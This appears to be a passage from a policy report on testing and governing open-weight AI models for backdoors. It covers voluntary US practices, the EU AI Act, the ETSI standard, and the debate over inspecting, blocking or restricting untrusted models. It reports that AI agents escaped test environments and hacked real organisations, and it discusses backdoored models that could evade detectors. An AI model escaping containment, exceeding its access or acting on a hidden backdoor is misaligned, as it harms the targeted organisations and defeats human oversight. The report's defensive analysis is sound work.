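Developers of open-weight models still do little testing designed for such models. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four practices they consider suitable. One family met all four, and most met none. The practices are the researchers' own proposal, not an agreed standard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

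### What US agencies ask of independent testers

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the NSA and a centre at the US Department of Commerce published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents. Several companies' agents had escaped from test environments that summer. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want developers to work more openly with "independent, external auditors", who would assess how well a company controls and monitors its agents during tests. The agencies also recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before a company relies on them.

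Johnson also reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, for outside assessments. The critics ask why the companies don't hire established security firms. Those firms presumably know more about breaking out of a computer system but may know less about how models behave, so a good audit team would probably need both kinds of expertise.

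These audits would help the bank only indirectly, because the auditors would examine the developer's controls on agents, not search the published weights for backdoors. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices mainly concern incidents in which an agent acts without instructions. The agencies treat an intentionally backdoored model's actions as instructed, since an attacker is behind them. A triggered backdoor would therefore fall outside the main definition, though it could still be an ordinary cyber security incident.

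### Which requirements are binding

All the documents described so far are voluntary. Some organisations may also have to meet technical standards or legal duties, but these don't set a clear pass mark either.

#### The European standard

The main European standard on the subject is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published the current version in December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on guidelines from British and American security agencies and on a UK government code of practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes an earlier ETSI specification with the same title, which had 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions covering a system's life from design to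 retirement.

Standards of this type mostly list activities for organisations to carry out. Under the UK code, for example, developers should test models as part of a security assessment before release, but the code doesn't set a maximum rate of successful attacks. Two companies could both follow it and accept very different results.

The catalogue of EVS, Estonia's standards body, lists no directive or regulation behind the standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Organisations can therefore choose whether to follow the standard, unless a contract or another rule requires it. Following it would not automatically count as compliance with EU law.

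#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Once these rules apply, they would cover a system the bank built to judge people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only summarises emails would probably not be high-risk.

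Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for those that pose the greatest risks. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, run and document adversarial tests, and adequately protect the models and their infrastructure. The Act does not specify which attacks to try, how long to test, or how many attacks may succeed.

Article 15 calls for an appropriate level of security, not proof that a model has no backdoor. The bank could show that it verified the files, searched for backdoors and restricted the system's access, but a regulator or court would still have to decide whether this was enough.

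#### The US testing framework and the White House accord

A US executive order of June 2026 set up a programme for developers to share powerful models with the government before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that participation is voluntary and that the government can have access for up to 30 days. The White House finished the framework for these tests in August 2026 but, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, did not disclose the document or the metrics. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

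The framework seems to address a different question from the bank's. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests of how well models can hack, not of whether they have been tampered with. Government testers might notice signs of tampering, but customers could not assume that the testers had looked for any.

Open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the programme. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) cites people familiar with a closed White House meeting on 4 August, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption. If the reports are right, the programme will produce no evidence about the models that organisations most often download and run themselves.

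The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, goes further on audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of oversight: controls on how models behave, internal teams that check these controls, outside auditors, and a board committee that reviews the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a December meeting, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These standards could eventually include pass marks, but each company might set its own.

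| Document | Binding? | Test method or pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-country guidance | No | Recommends general types of check; no pass mark |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice | No | Signature check before testing; shared tests followed in December 2026 |
| October 2026 practices from US agencies | No | External audits and attacks on the controls |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Not by itself | No maximum failure rate in the UK code it builds on |
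| EU AI Act | Yes, for the providers it covers | Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk; no numerical pass mark |
| US testing framework | No | Hacking tests with undisclosed metrics |
| White House accord | No formal enforcement | External audits; internal standards due in January 2027 |

### The dispute over untrusted models

No rule sets how much evidence is enough, so organisations have to decide what to do with a model that has passed the available checks but may still have a backdoor. Some people emphasise inspecting open weights, others want to block models from untrusted sources, and others would use such models but restrict what they can access.

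#### The case for inspecting open weights

More than 70 technology companies backed a July 2026 open letter against banning open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that open models increase transparency and let people find and fix vulnerabilities. The Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, adds in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that a closed system can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

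Good evidence supports part of this argument. Someone with the weights can run many checks that a customer limited to sending prompts can't, and Anthropic's auditing exercise suggests that this access helps. Open weights also let many researchers examine the same file, so one team's discovery can protect everyone who uses it.

The comparison with open-source software is less convincing, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, who argues that vulnerabilities in open models can be fixed because everybody can see them. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that fully open-source AI would require access to the training data and the full training method, among other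 things, as well as the weights. The Linux Foundation itself accepts that openness alone doesn't guarantee trust.

Supporters often cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that the safety restrictions of leading American models stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The case illustrates why defenders may need models they control. But Hugging Face used GLM to investigate an attack, not to show that GLM was free of backdoors, so the case isn't evidence that anyone can verify such a model.

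The main objection to open weights in this debate is misuse. The letter's signatories concede, in the text Microsoft published, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. Anthropic did not sign, and its head of international, Guillaume Princen, has said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Misuse of other copies doesn't affect a copy the bank has verified, but a bank that downloads from an unknown publisher could receive an altered version.

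Commercial interests also affect the debate. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business can help predict its position. NVIDIA benefits when more models create demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. However, Shivam reports that OpenAI and Google supported the letter, although neither joined the security alliance NVIDIA launched three days later.

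#### The case for blocking untrusted origins

Booz Allen recommends that the US government block Chinese and other untrusted models by default from government systems and critical infrastructure. The strongest argument for this is that the tests are weak. If a skilled developer can hide a backdoor that no available method will find, a clean result shouldn't reassure a defence ministry much. The ministry then has to consider who controlled the training, what they might want and whether their government could pressure them.

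Delay can also be expensive. Help Net Security reports that Booz Allen compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which the United States is still removing at a cost of billions of dollars. Qwen3-Coder, the model that did worst in Booz Allen's trials, is already part of several widely used programming tools. The US Department of War and some other agencies have barred Chinese models from government systems. In China, every generative AI service needs official approval, and no leading American model has it.

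Booz Allen acknowledges that its trials don't establish that Chinese developers plant backdoors. Supporters of a ban can reply that they don't need such proof, because they argue that tests can't settle the question. But the same reasoning applies to models from trusted countries. The intruder in the bank example could work in any developer's training cluster, and poisoned web pages can enter any large dataset. A ban might make deliberate sabotage by a foreign developer less likely, but it would do little about intruders or poisoned data.

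A ban also needs a workable definition of origin. Chang and colleagues accept that a publisher and its country matter for accountability, legal jurisdiction and operational risk. But a rule based on the publisher's country would admit the Nemotron models that NVIDIA built on Qwen's weights. A rule based on ancestry would exclude them, but regulators would need tests that can reliably trace a model's parents. They would also have to decide how to treat a model that learned from a Chinese model's answers but did not inherit its weights.

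Part of the concern about Chinese AI is about how companies handle user data, not about the models' weights. Straight Arrow News reports that South Korea temporarily removed the DeepSeek chatbot from app stores over allegations that the company had sent user data to China without consent. An organisation that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines without internet access would avoid that risk, but the weights could still contain a backdoor.

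Blocking can mean giving up large savings. Cybernews reports that Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. A company without sensitive government work may reasonably accept some added risk for such savings, while a weapons manufacturer may not.

#### The case for limiting what a model can reach

An organisation can also accept that its tests are incomplete and restrict the model. Most restrictions, such as denying the bank's assistant permission to make payments, work even if nobody knows whether the model has a backdoor.

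In May 2026, security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI agents. It identifies excessive access as a major risk and advises organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The October 2026 practices include more specific measures, according to National Law Review, advising companies to give an agent only the access it needs, run it on single-use machines, and allow connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway.

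Practitioners give similar advice about open-weight models. In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security recommends surrounding them with software that can, for example, run their code in an isolated environment. Microsoft and NVIDIA also advise several layers of controls that an organisation can update quickly, because retraining a model may take longer than an attacker needs to exploit a new weakness.

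The incidents of summer 2026 are a strong reason for caution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Johnson also reports that, according to security experts, these environments lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring. The escapes therefore show that leading companies had isolated their agents badly, but not how often an agent would escape from a well-built environment. Still, the US agencies tell companies to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes.

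Even perfect isolation can't prevent harm that comes from using a model's answers. Suppose a software company runs a coding model on a machine with no network connection, and the model adds a subtle flaw to a login page. The flaw still gets out when the company ships the product. A bank that follows a tampered model's loan recommendations faces the same problem. People or other software therefore have to check the answers, and how well they can do so depends on the task. Checking an arithmetic result is easy, but finding one deliberate mistake in 10,000 lines of code may be nearly as hard as writing the program.

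#### The facts that divide the positions

A rough formula helps to show where the disagreement lies. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a model has a backdoor, *d* is the chance that an assessment would detect it, and *L* is the loss if the assessment misses it and an attacker uses it. For an organisation that rejects any model in which it detects a backdoor,

expected loss = *p* · (1 − *d*) · *L*

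Inspection raises *d*, blocking suspicious suppliers lowers *p*, and restricting the model lowers *L*. As a made-up example, if *p* is 1%, *d* is 50% and *L* is $20 million, the expected loss is $100,000. Halving *p* would reduce this to $50,000, and so would raising *d* to 75%. If withdrawing the model's right to make payments instead lowered *L* to $200,000, the expected loss would fall to $1,000. For a coding model whose output goes into thousands of products, restrictions on access might hardly change *L*.

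Nobody seems to have measured *p* for models from any country. The available counts of malicious uploads mostly concern hostile code, not backdoors trained into the weights. Researchers have measured *d* only for backdoors that they or other researchers planted, and *d* could be close to zero against an attacker who tests a model with the same scanner before releasing it. An organisation can estimate *L* more easily because it knows which records and accounts the model can reach, but it may be wrong about how well its restrictions work.

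Better evidence on any of these points could change the conclusions. If investigators confirmed that a major foreign developer had deliberately planted a backdoor, the case for blocking that developer's models would be much stronger. If detectors regularly found backdoors that independent teams had designed to evade them, a clean result would be stronger evidence than it is now that a model has no backdoor. If agents kept escaping from environments that experts considered well built, organisations would have less reason to rely on restrictions.

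Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the July letter opposes a general ban on open weights, while Booz Allen's proposal covers government systems and critical infrastructure. A government could keep untrusted models out of its weapons programmes and still let an online shop use them to write product descriptions. The hard cases are organisations in between, such as the bank, which would save money by using an untrusted model but could lose much more if an attacker controlled it.
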